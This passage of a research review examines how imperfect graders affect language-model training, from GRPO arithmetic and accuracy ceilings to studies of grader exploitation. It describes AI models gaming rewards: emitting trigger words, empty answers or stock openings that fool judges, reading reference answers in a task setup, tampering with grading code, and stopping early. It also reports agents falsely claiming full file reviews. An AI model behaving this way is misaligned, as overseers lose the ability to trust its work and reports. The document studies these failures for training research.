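The bracket is the chance of at least one pass in K attempts, and it approaches 1 as K grows. Accuracy therefore approaches a / (a + b), the share of passes that are correct. Retrying makes a pass more likely but doesn't change that share.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, and the grader passes 10% of wrong work and all correct work:

| Attempts allowed | Correct work submitted | Wrong work submitted | No pass |
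|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 57.6% | 23.0% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 68.8% | 27.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 71.3% | 28.5% | 0.1% |
| No limit | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0% |

If a grader makes only false negatives, the agent needs more attempts but can still reach 100%. If the grader also makes false positives, both kinds of error lower the ceiling. In this example, rejecting half of the correct work would lower it from 71% to 56%.

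The ceiling is lowest on hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They treat 58% of the exercises as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The formula gives a ceiling of 96% on the easy exercises and 37% on the hard ones. Overall, retries could raise accuracy from 56% to at most 72%.

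Most of the easy exercises pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones. With the same figures, 84% of first-attempt passes are correct, 58% of second-attempt passes and 42% of third-attempt passes. If the harm from a wrong program equaled the benefit from a correct one, a third attempt would do more harm than good on average. When Stroebl and colleagues tested real programs from four models and counted the harm as four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even if computing cost nothing.

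They also compared models, using each benchmark's original tests as the grader and a much larger set of tests as the reference. For some weaker models, the ceiling was below the accuracy that OpenAI's GPT-4o reached in a single attempt, so those models could not match it with any number of retries. The true ceilings may be somewhat higher than estimated, because one of the two benchmarks was MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, and Zhang's audit found real bugs in only about half of the passing MBPP programs that failed the larger tests.

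Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have higher false discovery rates, which they call false-positive rates. The false discovery rate rises as a model's success rate falls, so their finding is compatible with *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often.

### How GRPO uses a verdict

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a training method that learns from failed runs as well as passes. The model makes several runs at the same task, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. GRPO then scores each run against the rest of its group:

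Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

Here Aᵢ is the run's advantage, rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in runs with positive advantages and less likely to repeat what it did in those with negative ones. The effect is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

If k of the G runs in a group pass, the mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √[(k/G)(1 − k/G)]. Each pass therefore gets an advantage of √[(G − k)/k], and each fail gets −√[k/(G − k)]. Two groups of eight runs show the effect of a single false positive:

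| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Each pass | Each fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct passes, one false positive, five fails | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| No correct run, one false positive, seven fails | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

In the first group, a perfect grader would have given the two correct runs +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. The false positive raises one wrong run from −0.58 to +1.29 and reduces the reward for the correct runs, but two of the three runs that training reinforces are still correct.

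In the second group, a perfect grader would have failed all eight runs. Every reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Because of the false positive, training instead reinforces a single run, which is wrong, and gives it an advantage twice as large as in the first group.

False positives therefore matter most on tasks the agent can't yet do. Suppose it succeeds on 1% of runs and the grader passes 5% of wrong ones. About 31% of groups of eight runs would contain a false positive and no correct run, while fewer than 8% would contain any correct run. Training would then reinforce wrong runs that pass the grader far more often than correct ones.

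Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the false positive's advantage would be 0.875 in the second group and 0.625 in the first, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2. DAPO, another variant, discards groups in which every run has the same reward. That saves computing time on tasks that are too hard, but DAPO would keep the second group because the false positive makes the rewards differ.

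### The index J

The effect of many verdicts is easiest to calculate if the grader's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the run was correct. A correct run then earns an average reward of 1 − f⁻ and a wrong run earns f⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − f⁺ − f⁻,

the same index that appeared in the correction for benchmark scores. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average reward over all its runs is f⁺ + pJ. Subtracting this from the two averages leaves (1 − p)J for a correct run and −pJ for a wrong one. A perfect grader has J = 1 and gives 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply the average learning signal by J.

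If J is above zero, correct runs pass more often than wrong ones, and training moves the model toward correct runs. If J is zero, both pass equally often, as they would if the grader chose at random, and training favors neither on average. If J is below zero, wrong runs pass more often, and training makes the model worse.

This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, σ, which also depends on the errors. For very large groups, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong runs is J/σ. A grader that passes 5% of wrong work and all correct work has a J of 0.95. If the agent succeeds on 1% of runs, this grader's false positives raise σ from 0.10 to 0.24, and the gap shrinks to about 40% of what a perfect grader would give. A value of J close to 1 therefore does not show that the errors are harmless on hard tasks.

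Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this gap into a prediction about the course of training. In their simplest model, the success rate changes at the speed

dp/dt = η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p rises towards 1 however noisy the grader is, so errors delay the result without changing it. They summarise this as "rate, not fate". With J at 0.5, for example, they expect training to need roughly twice as many steps. The formula also shows that learning is slow when p is close to zero, and that it never starts if the model can't produce any correct run.

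To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the correct verdicts at random. They did five training runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Without training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| J | f⁺ | f⁻ | Solved after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 points |
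| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 points |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 points |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 points |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 points |

The results match the predicted turning point at zero. The experiment ended while the noisier runs were still behind, so it doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up. A developer with a fixed budget would have got a worse model from the noisier training.

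The two rows with J = 0.3 also differ, possibly because of the division by σ. At a success rate of 12.8%, J/σ is about 2.3 times as large with 70% false negatives as with 70% false positives, and the measured gain was 1.8 times as large. This comparison is rough because success rates varied between problems and changed during training, but it supports treating false positives as the more harmful error when the model rarely succeeds.

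Random errors can also do more damage than J predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for a share of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, close to its 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards flipped on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4.

### Random flips of groups and of single runs

How much random error training tolerates also depends on whether the errors affect runs together or separately. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, each with three tests, and rewarded each run by the share of tests it passed. In their main experiment, they occasionally reversed every test result for every run in a group, and randomly chose the affected groups again each time a problem came up.

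Later papers often cite the study as evidence that training tolerates such errors up to a rate of 15%. The study itself reports average scores within 1 percentage point of those from clean training at every rate it tried up to 20%, and about 2 points lower at 30%. Scores fell sharply at error rates of 40% and above. The intervals are wide, though, and the one for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

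Reversing every grade in a group is a mild error because it only changes the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability ε, a clean advantage A becomes (1 − ε)A − εA = (1 − 2ε)A on average. This is exactly J times the clean advantage, since f⁺ and f⁻ both equal ε. At ε = 20%, the average advantage shrinks to 0.6A but keeps the correct sign.

Flipping results separately did more harm at the same rate of 10%:

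| What the errors reversed | Best score, Qwen3 8B | Best score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's result for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for a single run | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two training runs, so the exact order is uncertain. The GRPO arithmetic may partly explain the gap. With pass/fail rewards, reversing the grades of a whole group of eight wrong runs would pass all eight and make their advantages zero. Flipping each grade separately with a 10% chance would create at least one false positive in 57% of such groups, and a lone false positive gets an advantage of +2.65. A real grader that wrongly passes some runs in a group and not others is closer to the second case.

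Plesner and colleagues also caution that their flips don't represent a grader's lasting blind spots. Zhang points out that errors from such blind spots don't average out over training.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Lasting blind spots are systematic errors, which depend on some property of the output besides its correctness. Suppose a grader passes every correct answer, but also passes any wrong answer that contains a certain word, and 2% of wrong answers contain it. The false-positive rate is then 2% and J is 0.98, which looks nearly perfect. But wrong answers with the word earn the full reward every time, so training can make the word more common. If every answer eventually contains it, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is zero. With random errors, the model can't change a wrong answer's chance of passing.

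In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could calculate every correct answer, so they could add one kind of error to the grader at a time and still measure the model's true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, at a difficulty where both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect grader.

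| Error added to the grader | Main effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random flips | slower improvement |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | slower improvement |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | much slower improvement |
| Passes wrong answers close to the right number | stops improving too early |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | stops improving too early |
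| Passes any answer containing "python" | falls to almost zero |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm. The grader that rejected English answers began with a false-negative rate close to 100%, but Qwen got around it by switching to Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repeated English words that made the language detector fail. After that, the models could earn rewards only by getting the sums right.

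When the grader accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every run then passed, so the advantages within each group were close to zero and learning stalled.

The two trigger words led to different results because the model behaved differently with each. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then worked through the sum much as before. With "python", it wrote code, made up the code's output and gave that as the answer. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

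The collapse happened because the "python" error rewarded a way of answering that usually produced the wrong number. J can't account for it. These graders never rejected a correct answer, so J was 1 − f⁺ and could not fall below zero. Under the random-error model, training would at worst have stalled.

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues calculate each trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would receive from a perfect grader. A negative value means that these outputs tend to be worse than the model's other answers to the same question.

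They then repeated the experiment with various short trigger phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model could exploit them, but those with a positive one could still spread because the model picked them up along with correct behaviour.

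According to Gupta and Joshi, the models didn't exploit another trigger, which earned a false pass only half the time, because its conditional advantage was too low. A different trigger with the same reliability might still have spread, because a 50% chance of a reward is higher than the roughly 20% chance that an average answer had at the start of training.

A grader with a lower initial false-positive rate can do more harm in training. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right number. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but training went worse, probably because the grader now pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

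The experiments show that a grader can cause a collapse even if its error rate was low before training. They don't show how often real graders do this, because the trigger words were artificial and the models were small.

### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

A developer who knows the two error rates can try to cancel their effect during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections to the gradient, the calculation that determines how training changes the model.

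The backward correction replaces each reward r with (r − f⁺)/J, the same formula that corrects a benchmark score. If f⁺ is 15% and f⁻ is 5%, a pass becomes 1.0625 and a fail becomes −0.1875. Correct runs pass 95% of the time, so their corrected reward averages 1, while wrong runs pass 15% of the time, so theirs averages 0.

The correction has no effect if GRPO then standardises the rewards as usual. In the group with three passes, the corrected rewards would still give advantages of +1.29 and −0.77, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes the rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in place of the usual advantages.

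The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It weights each pass by f⁻ and each fail by f⁻ − 1, here +0.05 and −0.95. These weights average 0 for correct runs and −J for wrong ones. Making wrong runs less likely leaves more probability for correct ones, so the average update still points in the right direction, and the false-positive rate affects only its size.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. They treat every accepted answer as correct. This is reasonable for a strict answer checker, but a lenient judge's false positives would inflate the count of correct answers and make the estimated false-negative rate too low.

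These corrections suit cases where errors are random, their rates are stable and well measured, and J is well above zero. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved training on mathematics problems, and that the forward correction was more stable when errors were frequent. The backward correction becomes erratic as J approaches zero. If f⁺ is 50% and f⁻ is 40%, for example, a pass counts as +5 and a fail as −5, so a few wrong verdicts can dominate an update.

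Some of the correction's apparent benefit may come from other training settings. Uncorrected training moves in the right direction when J is positive, and Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, random flips lowered performance by up to 30.7 points, but in a short test, restoring clipping alone, a standard limit on the size of updates, recovered about 6 points.

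Neither correction can remove a loophole, because both give every pass the same weight. A wrong answer containing "python" still gets the same reward as a correct one. The error rates also change as the model learns the trigger, so an estimate from the start of training becomes useless. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains when errors depend on the content of an answer. They report good results in tests with more complex errors, but a correction that uses only overall error rates can't distinguish false passes from correct ones.

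Using a reliable grader on some training steps does supply that information. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect grader on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays. With a trigger that caused collapse, one step in ten only slowed the decline, and preventing it required a perfect grader on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers, so the faulty grader's false-positive rate still rose to 100%.

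## Training runs whose graders accepted wrong work

In most of the training experiments described so far, researchers planted the errors themselves. Zhang instead studied the effect of a grader's own errors by training small models on short Python exercises from MBPP, rewarding some with the benchmark's original tests and others with much stronger ones. The original tests gave more reward, but both groups did about equally well on new exercises. Training against language-model judges has sometimes gone much worse. In two studies, models learned to return nothing, or only the opening words of a solution, because the judge accepted such answers.

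### Identical training with weak and strong tests

Zhang preregistered the design and main criterion of the experiment, which appeared in July 2026. Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with GRPO on 250 exercises for 400 steps, in groups of eight programs. In one version, a program earned a reward if it passed the exercise's original tests, about three on average. In the other, it had to pass about 105 other tests instead. Both versions used the same exercises, settings and five random seeds.

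After training, Zhang evaluated the models on 292 exercises they had not trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, and scored all their answers with the extra tests.

The weak tests rewarded about 59% of the programs written during training and the strong tests about 50%, a difference of 8.37 points. On the new exercises, the models trained with strong tests scored 0.20 points higher than those trained with weak tests (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to count a loss of less than 1.5 points as small, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75.

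That margin is wide compared with the models' small improvement. Training raised scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP exercises and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. The experiment rules out a large loss, but weak tests could still have eliminated about a third of the improvement.

The weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the strong tests. These were 8.8% of all programs written in that version and about 15% of those rewarded. (The paper once calls the 8.8% a share of rewarded programs, which doesn't fit its other counts.) Zhang confirmed a real bug in 47.57% of the 2,821 programs. Most of the others failed for reasons that had little to do with the program, such as a faulty extra test, an input that broke the exercise's rules or a time limit. The estimated share with real bugs started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang added rules for these exceptions.

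About one in 14 rewarded programs therefore had a confirmed bug. If only those bugs are counted, and the original tests are assumed to have rejected no correct programs, the false-positive rate was about 9% and J was about 0.9. At that level, random errors would do little more than slow training.

### Predicting where the false positives would fall

Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each exercise and ran the weak and strong tests on all of them. An exercise's leakiness is the percentage of programs passing its weak tests that fail its strong ones. For example, if ten programs pass the weak tests and four of those fail the strong ones, the leakiness is 40%.

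This audit predicted well where false positives would appear during training. The rank correlation between an exercise's leakiness and the share of its rewarded programs that were false positives was 0.80 (1 would mean identical rankings), and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. On the 77 exercises the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the strong tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

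The false positives were also concentrated: repairing the tests for the worst 18 exercises would have removed about half of them, although in some of those exercises the extra tests were at fault. The audit found no false positives on 74 exercises where training later exposed some, because its sample of 16 programs per exercise was too small to catch rare errors.

Zhang repeated the whole experiment with two other models:

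| Model | Correlation with the audit | False positives with a confirmed bug | Extra false positives on flagged exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 47.57% | 43.8 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.81 | 45.37% | 45.6 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 62.78% | 34.4 points |

The last column gives the difference between flagged and other exercises in the share of rewarded programs that were false positives. Llama's share of confirmed bugs is the least certain of the three because its failures were reviewed in the least detail.

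A developer could run this audit before any training, but would need a stronger set of tests to compare with. The audit predicts where suspect programs will be rewarded, but not how much harm this will do.

### Selecting errors the model already made

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, too small a change to distinguish from chance. A model that was learning to exploit the weak tests should have produced more false positives over time.

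The models made the same mistakes before training. Zhang picked 11 persistent errors and generated new programs from the untrained versions of all three models. Among the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones, nine of the 11 errors were at least as common as they had been during training, so training had not created them.

The models also did not keep producing the same wrong program. For the most common persistent error, all 55 programs with a confirmed bug were different. This is weaker evidence, since programs that look different can contain the same mistake.

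GRPO could have reinforced the grading errors. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the strong tests. In other groups, correct programs and false positives earned the same advantage, so the reward did not favor either.

The errors may not have spread because the models had little practice on any one exercise. The published counts imply 16 programs per step, or two groups of eight. Over 400 steps that is 800 groups for 250 exercises, so each model was given each exercise only about three times. A faulty program that passes one exercise's tests usually won't pass another's, so three rounds may be too few for a model to learn to repeat it.

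Zhang trained DeepSeek and Llama for longer, running 800 steps with three seeds each, and the share of false positives still did not grow. The result is fairly strong for DeepSeek, but for Llama the test had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

The overall average could also hide harm on particular exercises. On 47 new exercises whose original tests were leaky, Qwen scored 1.6 points lower after training with weak tests than with strong ones, while DeepSeek scored about 1.4 points higher. Zhang therefore treats these differences as exploratory. None of the experiments used a model larger than 1.5 billion parameters or a task longer than a short exercise, so they are weak evidence about large models that work on a task for hours.

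### Judges that passed empty answers and stock openings

Runs graded by a model-based judge went wrong after a similar amount of training. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 500 mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 answers per step. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, decided which answers earned a reward. They repeated the training with ten seeds and counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly passed at least 200 of the run's roughly 8,000 answers.

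Five of the ten models collapsed. On GSM8K, a second, easier set of problems, three of ten did. Across both sets, 88% of the wrong answers that the grader passed were empty. Gupta and Joshi report in their October 2026 survey that the collapsed models settled on empty answers within about 170 steps.

The collapsed runs varied widely in severity. They averaged 655 false positives on the first set, but the median was 168, so a few very bad runs account for most of the average. The researchers then trained the judge to reject wrong answers and a collection of short strings known to fool such judges. With the retrained judge, the average fell to 42 and none of the ten runs collapsed. The judge also almost stopped passing empty answers, which its training had not targeted. This is good evidence that the original judge caused the collapses. Two of the ten models still ended up writing very short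 answers, so short answers alone don't prove that a model is exploiting a weakness in its judge.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives in three training runs with the original judge. Li and colleagues suggest that it exploited the judge less because it could solve more of the problems. This is plausible, but three runs are too few to establish it. If the larger model also had a 50% chance of collapsing in each run, all three runs would still avoid collapse about one time in eight.

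The researchers also tried a judge built specifically to check answers. All five training runs that used it collapsed, though in a different way. When a solution stopped before giving an answer, the judge generated the missing answer itself and passed the solution.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure by accident, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer. During one training run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became stock openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no solution after them. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

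In tests outside training, the same judge passed the opening "Thought process:" 67% to 91% of the time, depending on the set of questions. A model could therefore use the same opening on every question and probably be rewarded on most of them.

### Terminal agents trained on filtered tasks

All of these models wrote a single answer rather than a series of commands. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, examined TMax, a public collection of 14,399 artificial tasks for training agents that work in a terminal. They had GPT-5.4 read each task's instructions, tests and setup, then choose one of eight labels. It labelled 40.4% of tasks as having tests too weak to show that the agent had done the work, and found no fault in 35.8%.

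In one of the weak tasks, the agent has to write a C program that watches a folder for new log files and updates a set of totals. The tests check that a program with the right name is running, that the output files exist and that the totals are correct, but not whether the program is written in C or uses the required file-watching method. In another task, the agent has to repair several configuration files and write a script that produces a report from them. The tests look for the expected lines in the report but never run the script, so an agent could pass by typing the report by hand.

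In some tasks, the agent could read the answers. One task required it to recover nine numbers from a voice recording and write a program that applied them. The setup also contained the reference program that the tests used for comparison. In one run, the agent opened that program and read the numbers from it. It could then write a program that matched the reference without listening to the recording.

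GPT-5.4's labels are only approximate. Yao and colleagues (not the τ-bench team) had Claude Opus 4.8 label 120 of the tasks without seeing the original labels. It found a fault in 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had called faulty, but agreed on only six of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called clean, so tasks that pass the filter may still have weak tests. The two models chose the same label, out of eight, for 22.5% of the tasks, partly because a task can have several faults.

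The researchers removed every faulty task and every task that GPT-5.4 failed on both of its attempts, which left about 3,500 tasks. They trained four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on this smaller set and compared them with the same models trained on the full collection. The smaller set produced gains that were on average 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

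Training on fewer but better tasks seems to have produced better agents, but the comparison can't show how much weak tests had held back the agents trained on the full collection. Only a little over half of the removed tasks were dropped for weak tests. The rest were too hard or had other faults, such as missing files or tests that rejected good work. The researchers also changed parts of the training setup and took the scores for the full collection from its creators' report.

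A comparison between two 8-billion-parameter agents is even harder to interpret. The agent trained on the filtered set averaged 19.4 out of 100 on four benchmarks, while one trained on the full collection averaged 14.6. But the higher-scoring agent had first learned from thousands of example runs, used different software to operate the terminal and was penalized for repeating itself.

Yao and colleagues saw a result closer to the judge collapses when they trained agents on TermiGen, another collection, which they had not filtered. They gave agents half of the reward in proportion to the tests passed and the other half only for passing all of them. Scores rose on tasks like those in training but fell on the outside benchmarks, and the agents' outputs became shorter. From the records, they concluded that the agents had learned to satisfy some of the tests and then stop early.

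An agent that does half of a task may have earned half of the reward, so this is not purely a problem of false positives. The starting model also mattered. A model that can finish the tasks has less to gain from stopping early, and when the researchers began with a model that had learned from a wider range of example runs, training with the same reward improved its benchmark scores.

### Why some errors spread

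The experiments with the MBPP tests and the mathematics judge both trained small models with GRPO, on 16 outputs per step, for a similar number of steps, so the length of training doesn't explain why only the judge experiment produced collapses. The wrong outputs that passed were very different. A model needed a different faulty program for each MBPP exercise, but the same empty answer could earn a reward from the judge on many problems, so practice on any problem made that answer more common on the others.

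Graders that are ordinary programs can also accept wrong work. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on logic puzzles in which a model had to find a rule that explained how examples were labelled. The checker tested only whether the labels came out right. Trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, a shortcut that works on any puzzle of this kind. From about step 250, the checker's score kept rising while real progress stalled.

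| Grader | Wrong output that earned a reward | Useful on many tasks? | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP's original tests | a different faulty program for each exercise | rarely | no growth in false positives |
| Qwen3-30B | an empty answer | yes | 5 of 10 training runs collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-72B | a stock opening | yes | nearly all outputs became the opening |
| Logic checker | a list of labels | yes | real progress stalled |
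| TermiGen tests, with partial rewards | incomplete work | yes | lower scores on outside benchmarks |

A model must also produce the wrong output at least occasionally before training can reinforce it. This may be why only five of the ten seeds collapsed on the first set of mathematics problems, even though the judge had the same weakness in every run. Gupta and Joshi report a similar difference between models in an experiment where models could tamper with the grading code. After learning from examples that included some tampering, two of six models, both from the Qwen family, adopted it during further training. Llama-3.1-8B did so little or not at all.

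Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a grading error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. They class the grading errors in the MBPP experiment as ones a model can't exploit. That is slightly too strong, because the models collected rewards for faulty programs throughout training, although they didn't learn to collect more of them.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiments were not designed as a joint test of it, and they used different models, tasks and graders. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several of the main results depend on a single seed or a single pairing of model and judge.

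The survey, which covers work up to September 2026, states that training studies of agentic grading "do not yet exist". The TMax comparison trained agents, but it changed both the tasks and the graders. A controlled version would follow Zhang's design. It would train the same agent twice on the same terminal tasks, once with the original tests and once with repaired ones, then score both trained agents on new tasks with repaired tests.

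The MBPP result may not hold for agents trained on terminal tasks. MBPP's tests were weak in a different way for each exercise, but many weak terminal tests share the fault of accepting any output with the right files and format. An agent that learned to produce plausible files without doing the work could earn rewards on many tasks, much as an empty answer earned them from the mathematics judge.

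## Whether false positives teach agents to claim success

At the end of a run, an agent usually writes a message reporting what it did. Overclaiming means reporting more work or more success than the run achieved. There is a simple argument that false positives teach agents to overclaim:

1. An outcome reward applies to the whole run, including the final message.
2. Unsuccessful runs often end with a claim of success.
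3. A false positive rewards such a run.
4. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to claim success when it has not done the work.

The premises are mostly true, but they don't establish the conclusion unless claiming success makes a wrong run more likely to pass.

The reward usually covers the agent's message, since GRPO applies a run's advantage to everything the agent wrote. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a different approach, in which the model writes a confession in addition to its main answer. A second reward model scores only the confession, for completeness and accuracy, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

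False positives also reinforce wrong behaviour, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out for coding agents, provided that other runs in the group fail.

### How often unfinished runs end with a false claim

The best evidence on agents' reports comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), in which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues gave 12 models five file-review jobs. The agents had to plan a software team's next sprint from its backlog, vet 240 files of mathematical proofs, and review three code repositories for security, infrastructure and release problems. The researchers asked them to report how they had scoped their review.

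The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Grok-4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models. Each model did every job 20 times, except Gemini, which refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs.

A program checked the logs to see which files had reached the agent. The test was lenient and counted a file if the logs contained one line that appeared in no other file. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each final report with the list of files.

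| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | – |
| Missed files and said so | 152 | 19.6% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% |

The share of incomplete reviews in which the agent explicitly and falsely claimed a full review ranged from 9.8% for Grok-4.6 to 73.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 65.9% of its incomplete reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file.

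Runs that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as runs that had read nearly all of it, so most of these agents can't have just overlooked a file or two. The jobs also weren't too big for the models, since the largest set of files would have filled 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

The rates are probably higher than on ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thorough reading, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Unsuccessful runs often ended with a false claim, but they tested finished models, so the results do not show whether the models already did this before training. They suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion, but did not test this explanation, which they describe as beyond the scope of their work.

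### When a false report earns more than an honest one

Suppose an agent has to make a program read three date formats. It stops after two, and the tests happen to cover only those two. The same unfinished work could earn these rewards:

| Grader | Honest report: "The third format is unfinished" | False report: "All three formats work" |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for two of the formats | 1 | 1 |
| A judge that relies on the report | 0 | 1 |

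The tests produce a false positive in both cases, but they don't reward the false report more than the honest one. If eight runs stopped at this point, four with each report, the tests would pass all eight and every advantage would be zero. The judge would pass only the false reports, giving each an advantage of +1 and each honest report −1. Real judges fall between these two extremes, but Sun and colleagues found that they often accept failed runs whose agents declare success.

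Tests may also pass some wrong runs in a group and reject others. Training then reinforces the message in a run that passed, which is usually the kind the agent already tended to write, but this doesn't favour false claims of success on average. Suppose six of eight wrong runs claim success and two admit failure, and the tests pass one run for reasons unrelated to its message. There is a 75% chance that the passing run claims success, in which case the advantages of the six claims add up to +0.76. There is a 25% chance that it admits failure, in which case they add up to −2.27. Weighted by these probabilities, the average total is zero.

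During a short training run, chance could still move an agent toward or away from claiming success, and the shift would more often be toward the message that was already common.

However, tests that ignore the agent's message can increase overclaiming by rewarding agents for stopping early. Suppose half-finished work passes 60% of the time, while an agent that continues finishes the job half the time and otherwise breaks the program and fails. Stopping then passes more often than continuing (60% versus 50%), so training makes unfinished work more common. If the agent keeps claiming success in 80% of its unfinished runs, and those runs increase from 20% to 50% of the total, false claims rise from 16% to 40% of all runs.

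### Training with a reward for an unchecked claim

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested what happens when models are rewarded for the claim itself. They trained two small coding models (under 4 billion parameters each) to decide whether short Python functions were correct. Half of the functions contained a bug, such as using n − 2 instead of n − 1 in the formula for a term of an arithmetic progression.

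A model could answer "correct" and always receive a reward b, even if the function had a bug. Or it could answer "buggy" and give an input to prove it, which earned a reward r only if the function failed on that input. Each reward for calling a buggy function correct was therefore a false positive.

If an input that exposes the bug earns r, and a fraction p of the model's inputs do so, reporting bugs earns pr on average. A false claim earns b, so training should favor false claims when pr/b is below 1. One model started with p at 73.5%, so r had to be 1.36 times b for reporting bugs to earn as much as false claims. Both models almost stopped reporting bugs when pr/b was 0.95 and kept reporting them when it was 2. These results come from one training run per model at each setting.

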